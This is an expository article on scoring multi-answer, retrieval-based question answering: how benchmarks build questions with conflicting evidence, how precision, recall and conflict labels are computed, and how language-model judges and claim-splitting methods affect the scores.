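# Scoring multi-answer responses from retrieved evidence, and the limits of language-model judges

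## Questions with several answers, and what a consistent response looks like

Many questions have more than one correct answer. Someone who asks which players the Brooklyn Nets drafted, for example, wants a list. If the question is what aspartame does to the body, sources agree on some effects and dispute others. Language models now answer many such *multi-answer questions* from retrieved documents. Researchers test whether the response gives all the answers that the documents support and whether it tells the reader which answers contradict one another. A second language model usually grades the response, so the score depends on both models.

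Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual way to supply the documents. A search component picks passages from a large collection, such as Wikipedia or the web, and the language model uses these *retrieved passages* to answer the question. The search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude work this way. This gives a model access to facts too recent or too obscure for it to have learned in training, but it also exposes the model to any disagreements in the passages. Such disagreements are common. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that searches for a quarter of open-domain questions return contradictory evidence, even when the question is unambiguous.

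Annotators write a list of *reference answers* to each question, against which responses are graded. Suppose the question is which domestic pets can test positive for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, and the list is dogs, cats and ferrets. A response that names dogs, cats, goldfish and parrots includes two of the three reference answers, so its recall is 2/3. Two of its four answers are right, so its precision is 1/2. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.57 here. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model that gets high precision by giving few answers still scores poorly if its recall is low. *TCMQA* (2026), a test of traditional Chinese medicine with multiple-choice items, gives an example. On items with several correct options, a small model named 1.84 options on average where the answer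 had 3.50. Its precision was 81.3% and its recall 42.2%.

Scoring a response still requires deciding whether it contains a given answer. A *language-model judge* is a language model instructed to make that decision. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) uses an early version whose prompt has four lines: the question (what was Beijing previously known as?), the reference answer (Peking), the candidate answer (Jicheng), and a request to say whether the candidate is correct.

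### Pets and warming

The pets question comes from *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025), which pairs it with "What climate degree change is caused by greenhouse gases?" The passages for the second question give 0.45 °C and 0.8 °C.

Dogs, cats and ferrets are compatible answers because all three could test positive, so an ideal response lists them in a cohesive sentence. The two temperatures cannot both be true, so an ideal response gives both and marks the contrast, with "however" or in some other way. For example, it could say, "One source puts the warming at 0.45 °C; another, however, puts it at 0.8 °C."

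A response can include every answer and still fail to tell the reader that the sources disagree. Nachshoni and colleagues print failed responses of this kind for similar questions. One says that temperatures have risen "between 0.45 to 0.8". Another says that the rise was 0.45 °C until 1945 and 0.8 °C after that, which presents conflicting figures as successive ones. A response can also invent a conflict, for example by presenting dogs and ferrets as rival positions in a debate.

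*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical test for telling the two kinds of question apart. Answers are compatible if a single person could reasonably agree with all of them at once. For example, "CI" in a police context can mean Confidential Informant or Circle Inspector, and a person can accept both meanings. The test is a good one, but some cases are debatable. The warming question names no period, so two different figures could both hold if they covered different stretches of time. One of the printed failures concerns ice loss from Greenland, with "between 200 and 300" and "approximately 220" gigatonnes a year as the reference answers. A reasonable person could surely accept both, yet the example comes from the part of the test material set aside for conflicts.

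Researchers also disagree about what a response should do once a conflict is found. Nachshoni and colleagues hold that it should always report the conflict, while Cattan and colleagues hold that the right behaviour depends on the cause. Where opinions or research results differ, they want the response to summarise the sides neutrally. Where one source is out of date, the response should prefer the newer figure, and mentioning the old one is optional. For example, an older source may count 37 countries that recognise same-sex marriage and a newer one 38. Where a source is wrong, the response should ignore it. A model that leaves out an outdated figure therefore loses marks under Nachshoni and colleagues' scheme, even though Cattan and colleagues' scheme allows the omission.

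### Four things that go by the name of consistency

Calling the ideal response "consistent" is ambiguous. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research on consistency and found no commonly accepted definition, and some of the definitions in use contradict each other. For multi-answer questions, four meanings need to be distinguished.

One sense of consistency is that the answers agree with each other, which is close to what logicians mean. The pets response is consistent in this sense. The ideal warming response is not, because it contains two figures that cannot both be true. Including both figures makes it a good response, since it reports them without claiming that both are true.

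Another is agreement with the evidence, which researchers often call faithfulness or factual consistency. This is harder to judge when the documents disagree. Liu and colleagues point out that the established measures of faithfulness treat all the documents as one source, so a claim passes if any document supports it. By that standard, an answer that gives only "0.8 °C" is faithful. Their example is an answer from the search engine Perplexity, which said that everyone should get vaccinated, although two of the retrieved documents supported this and two contradicted it. Their measure instead checks each claim against each document separately and flags those that some documents support and others contradict.

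A third meaning is agreement with the reference, which is the list of answers the annotators wrote down. This is the meaning a grader can compute, but its accuracy depends on that list. A correct answer that the annotators overlooked will be counted as an error.

Finally, consistency can mean that a model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Many methods estimate a model's confidence from this agreement between runs, but they fail on questions with several correct answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model answers acetaminophen in 18 of 20 runs, and the method reports a confidence of 0.9. Asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache, the model is again right 18 times, but its answers are split between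 acetaminophen and ibuprofen, and the reported confidence falls to 0.3. In the paper's tests of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7% as the number of correct answers per question increased from one to six, while confidence measured this way fell from 51.3% to 35.9%.

A model that replied "0.8 °C" on every run would be stable and free of contradiction, and its reply would match at least one passage and one reference answer. It would still fail, because multi-answer scoring measures whether a response agrees with the evidence as a whole, including any disagreements within it. The reference serves as a stand-in for that evidence. Agreement among the answers matters only as a fact the response must report correctly, and agreement between runs is not scored.

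### The task, formally

Nachshoni and colleagues define the task with five objects:

- *q*, the question;
- *P* = {*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ}, the retrieved passages;
- *A* = {*a*₁, …, *a*ₘ}, the reference answers;
- *C*, the set of conflicting pairs, which contains {*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ} whenever *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ conflict;
- *y*, the response, in ordinary prose.

The model under test receives only *q* and *P*. It must write a response *y* that includes every answer in *A* and points out every conflict in *C*, but only the grader has *A* and *C*.

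For the pets question, *A* has three members and *C* is empty. For the warming question, *A* has two members and *C* contains the one pair they form, as with any yes-or-no question on which the sources disagree. With *m* answers there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 possible pairs, and perhaps only some of them conflict. For example, two of three reported effects of aspartame might contradict each other while nobody disputes the third. A response to such a question that said only "the sources disagree" would be true but not much use, so conflicts are listed pair by pair. Earlier tests checked only whether the response as a whole acknowledged a disagreement, so they could not detect whether it had correctly identified which answers conflicted.

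*y* is free text, not a list in a fixed format. This makes the task realistic, since people read prose, but it also creates most of the difficulty in scoring *y*.

### From compatible answers to conflicting ones

The first large tests of multi-answer questions were designed on the assumption that the answers would be compatible. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, re-examined a collection of real Google queries that other researchers had treated as having one answer each, and found that over half were ambiguous. For example, "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" could be answered with 4 November 2001, the date of the London premiere, or 16 November, the date it opened in cinemas. A model had to return every plausible answer, each with a reworded question to which it was the only right answer. This rewording removes the apparent conflict between the two dates.

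Datasets with longer answer lists followed. *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) has at least five answers to every question and an average of 13. *RoMQA* (Zhong, Shi and colleagues, 2022) averages about 109 answers to questions such as which pianists were born in Paris. These answers rarely conflict, because one pianist's birthplace has no bearing on another's. But reference lists can miss correct answers. One of the QAMPARI team spent up to 12 minutes on each of 200 test questions looking for missing answers, and found at least one for 70% of the questions. Adding them raised the models' precision, because some answers marked wrong had been right, but didn't change the models' ranking. Nachshoni and colleagues deal with this problem by computing precision against the passages instead of the reference list.

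Later work stopped assuming that the answers are compatible. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) starts from articles that Wikipedia's editors had tagged as contradictory and has 253 questions, each with two passages that give different answers. For example, one passage puts the number of monks who know the recipe for Chartreuse at two, and the other at three. A response is fully correct if it gives both answers and shows that they contradict each other, partially correct if it gives only one, and incorrect if it merges the two as if both could hold. Hiding a contradiction is therefore penalized more than overlooking half of the evidence. But because every question has exactly two passages that conflict, the dataset can't detect a model that reports a conflict every time. NatConfQA (Nachshoni and colleagues), which draws on existing fact-checking collections, allows any number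 of answers and includes questions with no conflict.

The documents retrieved for the older questions may always have conflicted more than they seemed to. *ConflictRAG* (2026), which describes a system for detecting such conflicts, reports at least one conflict in about 68% of 1,000 AmbigQA questions. That figure probably includes both true contradictions and cases like the two Harry Potter dates, where the documents answer different readings of the question. A model that has only the documents faces the same problem in both cases.

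### Why string matching gave way to judges

For years, the standard way to grade an answer was to check whether it exactly matched one in the reference list, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. This worked tolerably while systems copied short phrases from passages, but became unreliable once language models began to reply in sentences. Kamalloo and colleagues had people check twelve systems' answers to 301 questions. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answered without worked examples and scored 12.6% by exact match but 71.4% by human judgment. When people graded the answers, another version of InstructGPT replaced the exact-match leader in first place. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) also found that rankings by string matching differed from people's rankings of the same models.

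Kamalloo and colleagues found that a language-model judge ranked systems more like human evaluators than exact match did. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two methods rank systems identically and around 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Agreement with the human ranking was 0.75 for the judge and 0.23 for exact match. But the judge was too lenient with long, fluent answers. It accepted 30 of 47 wrong answers that contained unsupported material, while GPT-4 in the same role accepted nine. The researchers concluded that nothing could yet replace human evaluation.

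Judges have improved since. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared several scoring methods with human verdicts on 1,288 answers. Exact match correlated with the human verdicts at 0.22, an F1 score based on shared words at 0.40, and the best judge, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, at 0.85. These answers were short and had a single reference each, which makes them about the easiest kind to judge.

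String matching has a more basic problem when answers conflict. The failed responses about warming contain both "0.45" and "0.8", so a string matcher would award them full recall even though they don't relate the two figures. No list of accepted spellings can capture that relation, so a grader has to understand the sentence.

Nachshoni and colleagues therefore use their judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, for three tasks. It splits the response into separate answers. It checks whether a given answer appears in a text, looking for the reference answers in the response and for the response's answers in the passages. It also checks whether a text, either the response or a passage, presents two given answers as conflicting. The tasks depend on one another. For example, if the judge splits "between 0.45 and 0.8" into two answers rather than one, it then has a pair to check for conflict.

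The researchers tested their prompts to a reasonable extent, both for the models under test and for the judge, but acknowledge that better prompts might improve or change the results. They also could not rule out contamination, meaning that the models had already seen the material used to make the questions, because developers do not fully document their models' training data.

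## How test questions and conflict labels are made

To test whether a model reports conflicts, researchers need questions on which sources disagree and a record of which answers conflict. Most passages on a topic don't contradict one another, so Nachshoni and colleagues built their dataset, NatConfQA, from fact-checking collections, in which other researchers had already gathered evidence for and against particular claims.

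### From a disputed claim to a question

Each record in a fact-checking collection pairs a claim with a piece of evidence and labels the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. If a claim has both supporting and refuting evidence, those pieces of evidence probably contradict each other. NatConfQA draws on two collections with many such claims. Both collections are public, so the models under test may have been trained on them.

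One collection, *CLIMATE-FEVER*, is about climate change. Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2020) took claims from scientific and sceptical websites and kept 1,535 that climate scientists considered checkable. A program retrieved five Wikipedia sentences for each claim, and annotators voted on whether each sentence supported or refuted it. 153 claims had both supporting and refuting evidence. The other collection, HealthVer, is about COVID-19. Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, took claims from Bing search results for 80 questions about the disease and compared them with abstracts of scientific articles.

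CLIMATE-FEVER and HealthVer both report how well their annotators agreed, using statistics that equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was 0.334 for CLIMATE-FEVER, which is low, and 0.76 for HealthVer. Even when the labels are correct, evidence labeled as supporting a claim may not contradict evidence labeled as refuting it. For example, one HealthVer claim is that vitamin D lowers your risk of COVID-19. The refuting evidence is a comparison of 51 countries that found no correlation between vitamin D levels and rates of recovery or death. The supporting evidence is a study in which people who were probably deficient tested positive more often (21.6% against 12.2%). Both findings can be true because the first is about surviving the disease and the second is about catching it.

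So people had to check each case. HealthVer had 477 claims with both kinds of evidence, but many were near-duplicates, so Nachshoni and colleagues first sampled one claim for each of 55 topics. They also replaced each evidence sentence with the passage it came from, because a search system would normally retrieve whole passages. For HealthVer this was the full abstract, and for CLIMATE-FEVER it was the surrounding Wikipedia paragraph. In all, they gave the annotators 188 groups of conflicting evidence.

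Two students then took half of the groups each and followed four steps:

1. Confirm that the supporting and refuting evidence really conflict.
2. Write a *wh-question* (one that begins with "what", "how much" and so on) that brings out the conflict, list the answers, and link each answer to its evidence.
3. Label every pair of answers as conflicting or non-conflicting.
4. Where possible, write a yes-or-no question on the same matter and link the evidence to "yes" and "no".

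The annotation tool showed the students questions and answers suggested by a language model, which they could edit. The researchers did not rely on models alone because even the best models often reported conflicts that did not exist, or wrote questions that failed to bring out real conflicts.

Nachshoni and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a claim that seas could rise by 10, 20 or 30 feet in perhaps 50 years. The annotators asked "How much will the sea level rise in upcoming decades?" and found three answers in the evidence: several metres in 50, 100 or 200 years; 59 centimetres this century; and between 30 and 130 centimetres by 2100. They marked "several metres" as conflicting with each of the other two, but did not mark those two as conflicting with each other, presumably because 59 centimetres falls within the range. The matching yes-or-no question is whether seas will rise by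 several metres in that time, which reduces the answers from three to two and the conflicts from two to one.

Some of these decisions are debatable. A rise of several metres within 200 years is compatible with a rise of 59 centimetres this century, if most of it comes later. The annotators were also inconsistent when one answer gave a range and another gave a figure inside it. In the question about Greenland's ice loss, they treated such a pair as a conflict.

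The students also wrote questions for claims that had no refuting evidence, skipping steps 1 and 3. The finished dataset has 269 conflicting instances and 408 non-conflicting ones, where an instance is a question with its passages, answers and conflicting pairs. The conflicting instances have an average of 5.6 passages of about 252 words each, so a model must read about 1,400 words to answer a question. Of these instances, 89 are wh-questions and 180 are yes-or-no questions, which can have only one conflicting pair. The pair-by-pair labels, the dataset's main novelty, therefore add information for at most a third of the conflicting instances.

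The researchers hired a third person to review 40 random instances, who confirmed 93% of the answers and 92% of the conflicting pairs. These rates are good, but the sample is small. If it had the same mix as the whole dataset, about 16 of the 40 instances contained a conflict, and the 92% is based on roughly 20 pairs. The reviewer also looked only at pairs the students had marked as conflicting, so the check could not find conflicts they had missed. Because the students worked on separate halves, nobody knows how often they would have labelled the same pair differently.

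### Answers the reference leaves out

The annotators took their answers from the evidence sentences, while the model under test receives the full passages. A 250-word passage can easily contain an answer that is not in the selected sentence. Nachshoni and colleagues acknowledge this, so they check a response's precision against the passages.

Checking precision against the passages solves only part of the problem, because recall still measures coverage of the answers the annotators wrote down. Suppose the reference answers are dogs, cats and ferrets, but the abstract that mentions ferrets testing positive for SARS-CoV-2 also mentions hamsters. A response that names all four animals gets full precision, whereas a check against the reference would have marked hamsters as an error. But it gets no credit for hamsters, so its score is the same as that of a response naming only the three reference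 animals. A response that names dogs, cats and hamsters has a recall of 2/3, although it gives as many correct answers as the one naming the three reference animals. A response's recall may therefore be higher or lower than its coverage of the passages.

Conflict labels can be incomplete in the same way. The label "non-conflicting" means that the fact-checkers found no refuting sentence among those they examined, but the rest of the passage may contain a contradictory figure. A model is not penalized for overlooking this conflict, and if it reports the conflict, the judge has to find it in the passages to mark the report as correct. In QAMPARI, adding missing answers did not change the ranking of models, which is somewhat reassuring, but that dataset was not designed to contain conflicts.

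### Other ways to obtain a conflict

Fact-checking collections supply conflicts only indirectly, and many researchers create their own. They replace a name in a real passage with another name, or ask a language model to write evidence for a false answer. In *ConflictRAG*, for example, GPT-4o inserted conflicts into questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. People checked 100 samples and found that 91% of the insertions had worked. The researchers warn that the insertions may have left artefacts, and they base their main conclusions on other datasets.

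Inserting conflicts takes little work, and the researcher knows exactly which statement is false. It may also be the only practical way to study misinformation, since Cattan and colleagues found just five cases of it when they ran real searches for 458 questions. But the method of insertion determines what the conflicts look like. Hou and colleagues note that artificial conflicts are mostly explicit, such as one name against another, while real ones can be subtler.

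In the worst case, a program can find the conflicts without understanding the texts. *X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) describes such a case. Its benchmark, X-RAMDocs-ZHEN, has 300 examples with short texts in Chinese, English or both. In some examples the Chinese and English texts support the same answer, and in others they contradict each other. The researchers generated the texts from templates, with phrases such as "the answer is". They then wrote a simple program, with no language model, that collected the answers next to these phrases and reported a conflict if they differed. The program scored 100%, but when the researchers removed the phrases, it scored 0% on a sample of 100 examples.

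The templates also reversed the ranking of the two systems tested. Kang and colleagues had designed a pipeline that extracts an answer from each document separately and then compares the answers. It scored 96.7% with the templates, while the same language model with a single plain prompt scored 87%. On the reworded sample, the pipeline scored 30% and the plain prompt 65%. When the researchers gave the pipeline the correct answer for each document, it scored 100% on both versions. So the hard part was finding the answers in the text, and the templates had made that trivial. The researchers ran and published this check themselves, but they had not completed a human review of the examples.

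WikiContradict avoids artificial conflicts by relying on contradictions tagged by Wikipedia editors. Hou and colleagues examined 261 of these tags, spending about half an hour on each, and judged only 130 valid. For every valid tag, they copied the two contradictory passages, edited them lightly so that each could stand alone, and wrote at least one question. About 36% of the resulting contradictions are implicit. For example, the reader has to subtract 1,195 from 1,959 to see that two passages about the sinking of the *Lusitania* disagree on the number of survivors.

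These conflicts are real, but they include only contradictions that an editor had noticed and nobody had yet fixed. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the tags may favour certain types of contradiction. The passages average 43 words, so a model does not have to search for the relevant sentence as it would in a full article.

A third source is web search on contested questions. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built ConflictingQA this way for *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, a study of which documents sway a model. GPT-4 wrote yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. Another model turned each question into an affirmative and a negative statement, and the researchers searched Google for both. Two language models then labelled each document's position, and the researchers kept only documents that both labelled the same way. They also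 removed any document from which the model under test drew an answer that differed from the label.

Searching for each side separately makes a dispute look more evenly balanced than an ordinary search might. The filters also discard documents whose position is unclear, which are probably the hardest for a model to summarise. Forcing every topic into a yes-or-no question also causes problems. One of the printed examples, "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?", cannot be answered "yes" or "no".

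DebateQA (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,941 debatable questions, some from ConflictingQA, and does not limit answers to yes or no. The researchers retrieved three to five documents per question from domains they considered trustworthy, such as .edu and .gov. GPT-4 extracted the points of view from the documents and expanded each into a longer explanation. Three annotators then checked the results and removed 767 of them. The choice of domains leaves out views that circulate mainly elsewhere. The list of viewpoints is also limited to those GPT-4 extracted, which the researchers found to be about 90% of those in the documents.

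DebateQA also doesn't label which viewpoints conflict. On whether birth order influences personality, it lists three viewpoints: birth order has no meaningful effect on the broad traits, firstborns score higher on intelligence, and birth order has no effect on extraversion or three other traits. The first and last largely repeat each other, and a person could accept all three. DebateQA can therefore be used to test whether a response is comprehensive, but not whether it identifies the right disagreements.

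The share of questions with conflicting evidence also varies by method. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to a quarter of ordinary unambiguous questions lead to contradictory evidence. The share is 40% in NatConfQA and 100% in WikiContradict, so a model that is too quick to report conflicts will look better on these datasets than it would in everyday use.

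### Why the sources disagree

NatConfQA's labels show which answers conflict but not why. *ConflictRAG* sorts its inserted conflicts into factual, temporal and opinion-based ones. Cattan and colleagues recorded the cause of naturally occurring conflicts for 458 questions from existing datasets, where each question had about nine search results. Two annotators with linguistic expertise classified every question independently and settled their disagreements by discussion, and a third reviewed the results. The mix of conflict types depends on which questions the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how often each type occurs on the web.

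| Type | Example | Appropriate response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | A direct answer, with no alternative views | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | The partial answers combined, without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | A neutral summary of each side that makes the disagreement explicit | 115 |
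| Outdated information | How many people have been on the International Space Station? | The newest figure; older ones are optional | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | An answer from reliable sources that ignores the wrong one | 5 |

If one source on public transportation favours the bus and another the car, a yes-or-no label would count them as contradictory, even though the answer depends on the city and both can be right. Annotators may need to read a good deal to notice such cases. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which look contradictory, but the full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history.

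For scoring, the most important distinction is between outdated information and a real dispute. One source on the space station gives 258 visitors as of May 2022, and another gives 279 as of March 2024. Both counts may have been right when they appeared, but only the newer one answers the question. If a response presents them as conflicting estimates, the reader will think the number is uncertain when it has gone up. For fasting and diabetes, by contrast, a response that gave only the most recent study would hide a real disagreement, since a newer study doesn't automatically overturn an older one.

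A scheme that rewards every reported conflict works well in the second case but badly in the first. Suppose the reference answers were 258 and 279, and annotators had marked them as conflicting. A response that gave only the current figure would have an answer recall of 1/2 and a conflict recall of 0, while one that gave both figures and called the number disputed would score 1 on both.

NatConfQA's prompts contain only the question and the passage text, whereas Cattan and colleagues also give the model each page's title, web address and, where available, publication date. Without dates, a model often can't tell which figure is current, so reporting both is safer, which is a point in NatConfQA's favour. Live search results often come with dates, so a test based on them would need to label the cause of each conflict as well as the conflict itself.

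## Splitting a response into separate answers

A model under test replies in prose, so a grader has to list the answers before counting them. Researchers call this step *response decomposition*. It takes the question and the response and returns a list of short statements. Nachshoni and colleagues instruct their judge, o4-mini, to "extract all distinct short answers that directly address the question". It should extract "dogs", "cats" and "ferrets" from "Dogs, cats and ferrets can all test positive". The prompt contains no worked examples and does not define "distinct", so the judge may count "dogs" and "puppies" as one answer or two.

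In NatConfQA, the list of separate answers affects only the precision scores. The judge works out recall from the full response, so a bad split leaves recall unchanged. Other measures depend more on the split. In ConflictScore, for example, the split determines the number of claims.

### How a split goes wrong

Suppose the question is "What does drug X do to blood pressure?" and the response is "X lowers blood pressure, but two trials found no effect." A good split gives two answers, "lowers blood pressure" and "no effect".

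Even this split loses the word "but", so the list doesn't show that the response contrasted the two findings. A grader that kept only the list could not tell this response from one that gave the findings in separate paragraphs without mentioning that they disagree. Nachshoni and colleagues' judge avoids this problem by going back to the full response to check whether it presents the two answers as conflicting.

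A worse split merges the answers into one, such as "lowers blood pressure in some trials". The judge then has no pair of answers to compare, so it misses the conflict that the response correctly reported. The judge might also average the two findings into an extra answer, such as "has a small effect". If the passages contain no such answer, precision falls from 2/2 to 2/3, and the model under test loses marks for the judge's mistake.

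Nachshoni and colleagues do not report how often o4-mini makes these errors. They compared its final scores with a person's, but that person had a broader instruction, to split the response into "independent facts or claims". The person might therefore have listed "two trials studied X", which is a fact but does not answer the question. Some of the disagreement between o4-mini and the person may come from how they split the response.

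In *Face4RAG*, a Chinese test of whether responses agree with their sources, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to preserve the links between statements, mainly links such as cause and effect. In one example, the source says that big data has spread with the rapid development of information technology, and the altered text says that the spread of big data led to that development. If a grader splits the altered text into "big data is spreading" and "information technology is developing rapidly", both pieces match the source and the grader misses the error.

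The researchers told GPT-4 to keep sentences together if they had a strong logical connection, replace pronouns with what they referred to, and otherwise preserve the original wording. GPT-4 then checked the facts in each piece and compared its logical structure with that of the source. On 1,299 constructed responses, this method classified 93.4% correctly. With a conventional splitting prompt, accuracy fell to 76.4%, and the detection rate for errors of cause and effect fell from 92.9% to 32.1%. Careful splitting alone was not enough, because the detection rate for these errors was only 35.7% when the researchers removed the comparison of logical structure.

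These constructed responses probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers built the dataset around the kinds of error their method targets. Among the inconsistent responses they collected from six language models, about 7% contained a logical error. Keeping linked statements together also causes a problem for multi-answer questions. If the sentence about X stays whole, its two answers are in one piece, and a grader cannot score them as a pair. Splitting the answers and then rereading the full response, as in NatConfQA, seems better here.

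### From FActScore to measures of the split

Much of the current work on splitting builds on FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to measure the accuracy of long texts. A language model breaks each sentence of a text into short claims, and a second step checks each claim against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims the source supports, so a biography with one wrong date among 30 claims scores 29/30 instead of failing outright.

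This percentage depends on how the model divides the text. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models and split each biography with six methods. The average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, depending on the method.

Most of that range comes from a single method, which extracted phrases with a grammatical parser and used a language model to turn them into sentences. It converted a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The other five methods prompted a language model to do the splitting, and their scores all fell between 33.0% and 35.3%. The parser-based method also changed the ranking of the models being scored. GPT-4 had the most accurate biographies under the other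 five methods but came third under the parser-based one, behind ChatGPT and a much weaker model, Alpaca 65B.

Wanner and colleagues then proposed DecompScore, which evaluates the splitters themselves by the average number of claims per text that the original sentences support. Scores ranged from 20.0 to 42.3. The best method was their own, which showed the model examples they had split by hand. Their hand-split examples followed Bertrand Russell's theory that complex statements are built from simple ones, each giving a property of one thing or a relation between two. The examples seemed to matter more than the instruction, since two prompts with different instructions but the same examples produced similar splits. The researchers also recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support. This would remove the invented "small effect" in the blood pressure example, but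 NatConfQA's procedure has no such filter.

Because DecompScore is a count, a splitter could raise it by repeating a claim in different words, as Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics*. Huang proposes three measures instead:

- *Completeness* is the probability, according to a trained classifier, that the claims taken together support the original text.
- *Correctness* is the share of claims that the original text supports.
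- *Semantic entropy* measures how varied the claims are. A program groups claims that mean the same thing into clusters and computes −Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*), where *P*(*C*) is the share of claims in cluster *C*.

A sentence left whole has an entropy of 0, while the two answers about X have an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Adding "X reduces blood pressure", which repeats the first answer, lowers it to 0.64. The measure therefore rewards splitting but penalizes repetition. None of the three measures directly tests whether the list still shows that two claims conflict.

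Better scores on these measures did not lead to better fact-checking. Huang trained a small model to do well on all three, and about 99% of the claims it produced were correct in the sense above. But all seven fact-checking programs Huang tried were less accurate with the model's claims than with the unsplit text. The best program's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.4%. Huang attributes the decline to the rule for combining verdicts, under which one unsupported claim makes the whole text count as unsupported.

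Splitters also have to trade accuracy against coverage. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, needed to split 1.7 million responses to measure how varied language models' claims are. They compared three splitting prompts, using a language-model judge whose ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 for quality and 0.68 for missing claims. The prompts scored 4.58, 4.67 and 4.69 for claim quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and missed an average of 0.06, 0.24 and 0.25 claims. The researchers chose the third prompt because faithful claims mattered more to them than complete lists. The first would probably be better for multi-answer questions, since it missed about a quarter as many claims and its quality was only slightly lower.

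Short claims can also lose the context that makes them true. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Keeping this as one claim makes the whole claim false if the year is wrong, but separating every part removes the date from the population figure. TriQua stores a core statement of subject, relation and object (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers. The core and the two qualifiers each count as one unit, so a wrong year makes only one of the three units false.

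This could help with conflicts, because qualifiers often determine whether two answers are compatible. For example, a list of short answers can easily omit the periods that the two warming figures cover.

The measured gains are modest, however. On biographies, TriQua's scores correlated with human ones at 0.89 to 0.91, depending on the language model, against 0.86 to 0.90 for an earlier system that used triples without qualifiers. When Liu and colleagues tested short claims with the evidence already supplied, not splitting worked best. With the larger of two models, checking the whole claim gave an F1 score of 86.2%, against 85.9% for TriQua. With the smaller one, the scores were 87.6% and 83.5%. The passages are also supplied for NatConfQA questions, and the responses are short because the answering prompt asks for a single sentence. But that sentence may contain several answers, and a verdict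 on the whole sentence would not show which were right.

### Splitting the response or the reference

All the methods so far split the response. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether it is better to split the reference. The judge received a question, a reference and a response, and had to call the response supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct response that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Zhang compared four designs, each of which needs only one call to the judge:

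- In *candidate-side decomposition*, the judge splits the response into claims and looks for each one in the reference.
- In *reference-side decomposition*, it splits the reference into claims and looks for each one in the response.
- In *bidirectional decomposition*, it does both.
- A *holistic judge* grades the whole response for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without splitting anything, and is told to disregard style.

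Zhang ran all four designs with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and ran the candidate-side and holistic designs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tests used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two responses per question, or 400 rows per dataset. One of the two responses was always an exact copy of the reference.

The other response varied by dataset. For ASQA, which has paragraph-length references for ambiguous questions, it contained the first half of the dataset's short answers, and for QAMPARI, the first half of the answer list. For TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, it was a false answer. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy, with the average number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per call in brackets.

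| Design | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate-side | 56.5% (475) | 92.8% (676) | 97.8% (285) |
| Holistic | 72.0% (410) | 99.8% (420) | 96.8% (292) |
| Reference-side | 93.3% (526) | 99.5% (701) | 97.3% (286) |
| Bidirectional | 80.3% (701) | 98.8% (981) | 98.0% (378) |

GPT-4.1's candidate-side score on ASQA is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by calling every response supported. With the candidate-side design, GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete responses as partially supported, compared with 46.5% with the holistic design and 87% with the reference-side design. The three designs ranked in the same order on ASQA with the other judges. Reference-side accuracy was 97.5% with Opus 4.6 and 86.8% with Gemini, and the holistic design beat the candidate-side one by 7 to 16 points across all four judges.

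One ASQA question is when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. The response gives only the 1923 date. With candidate-side decomposition, Opus 4.6 found that date in the reference and called the response supported, but with the holistic and reference-side designs it called the response partially supported.

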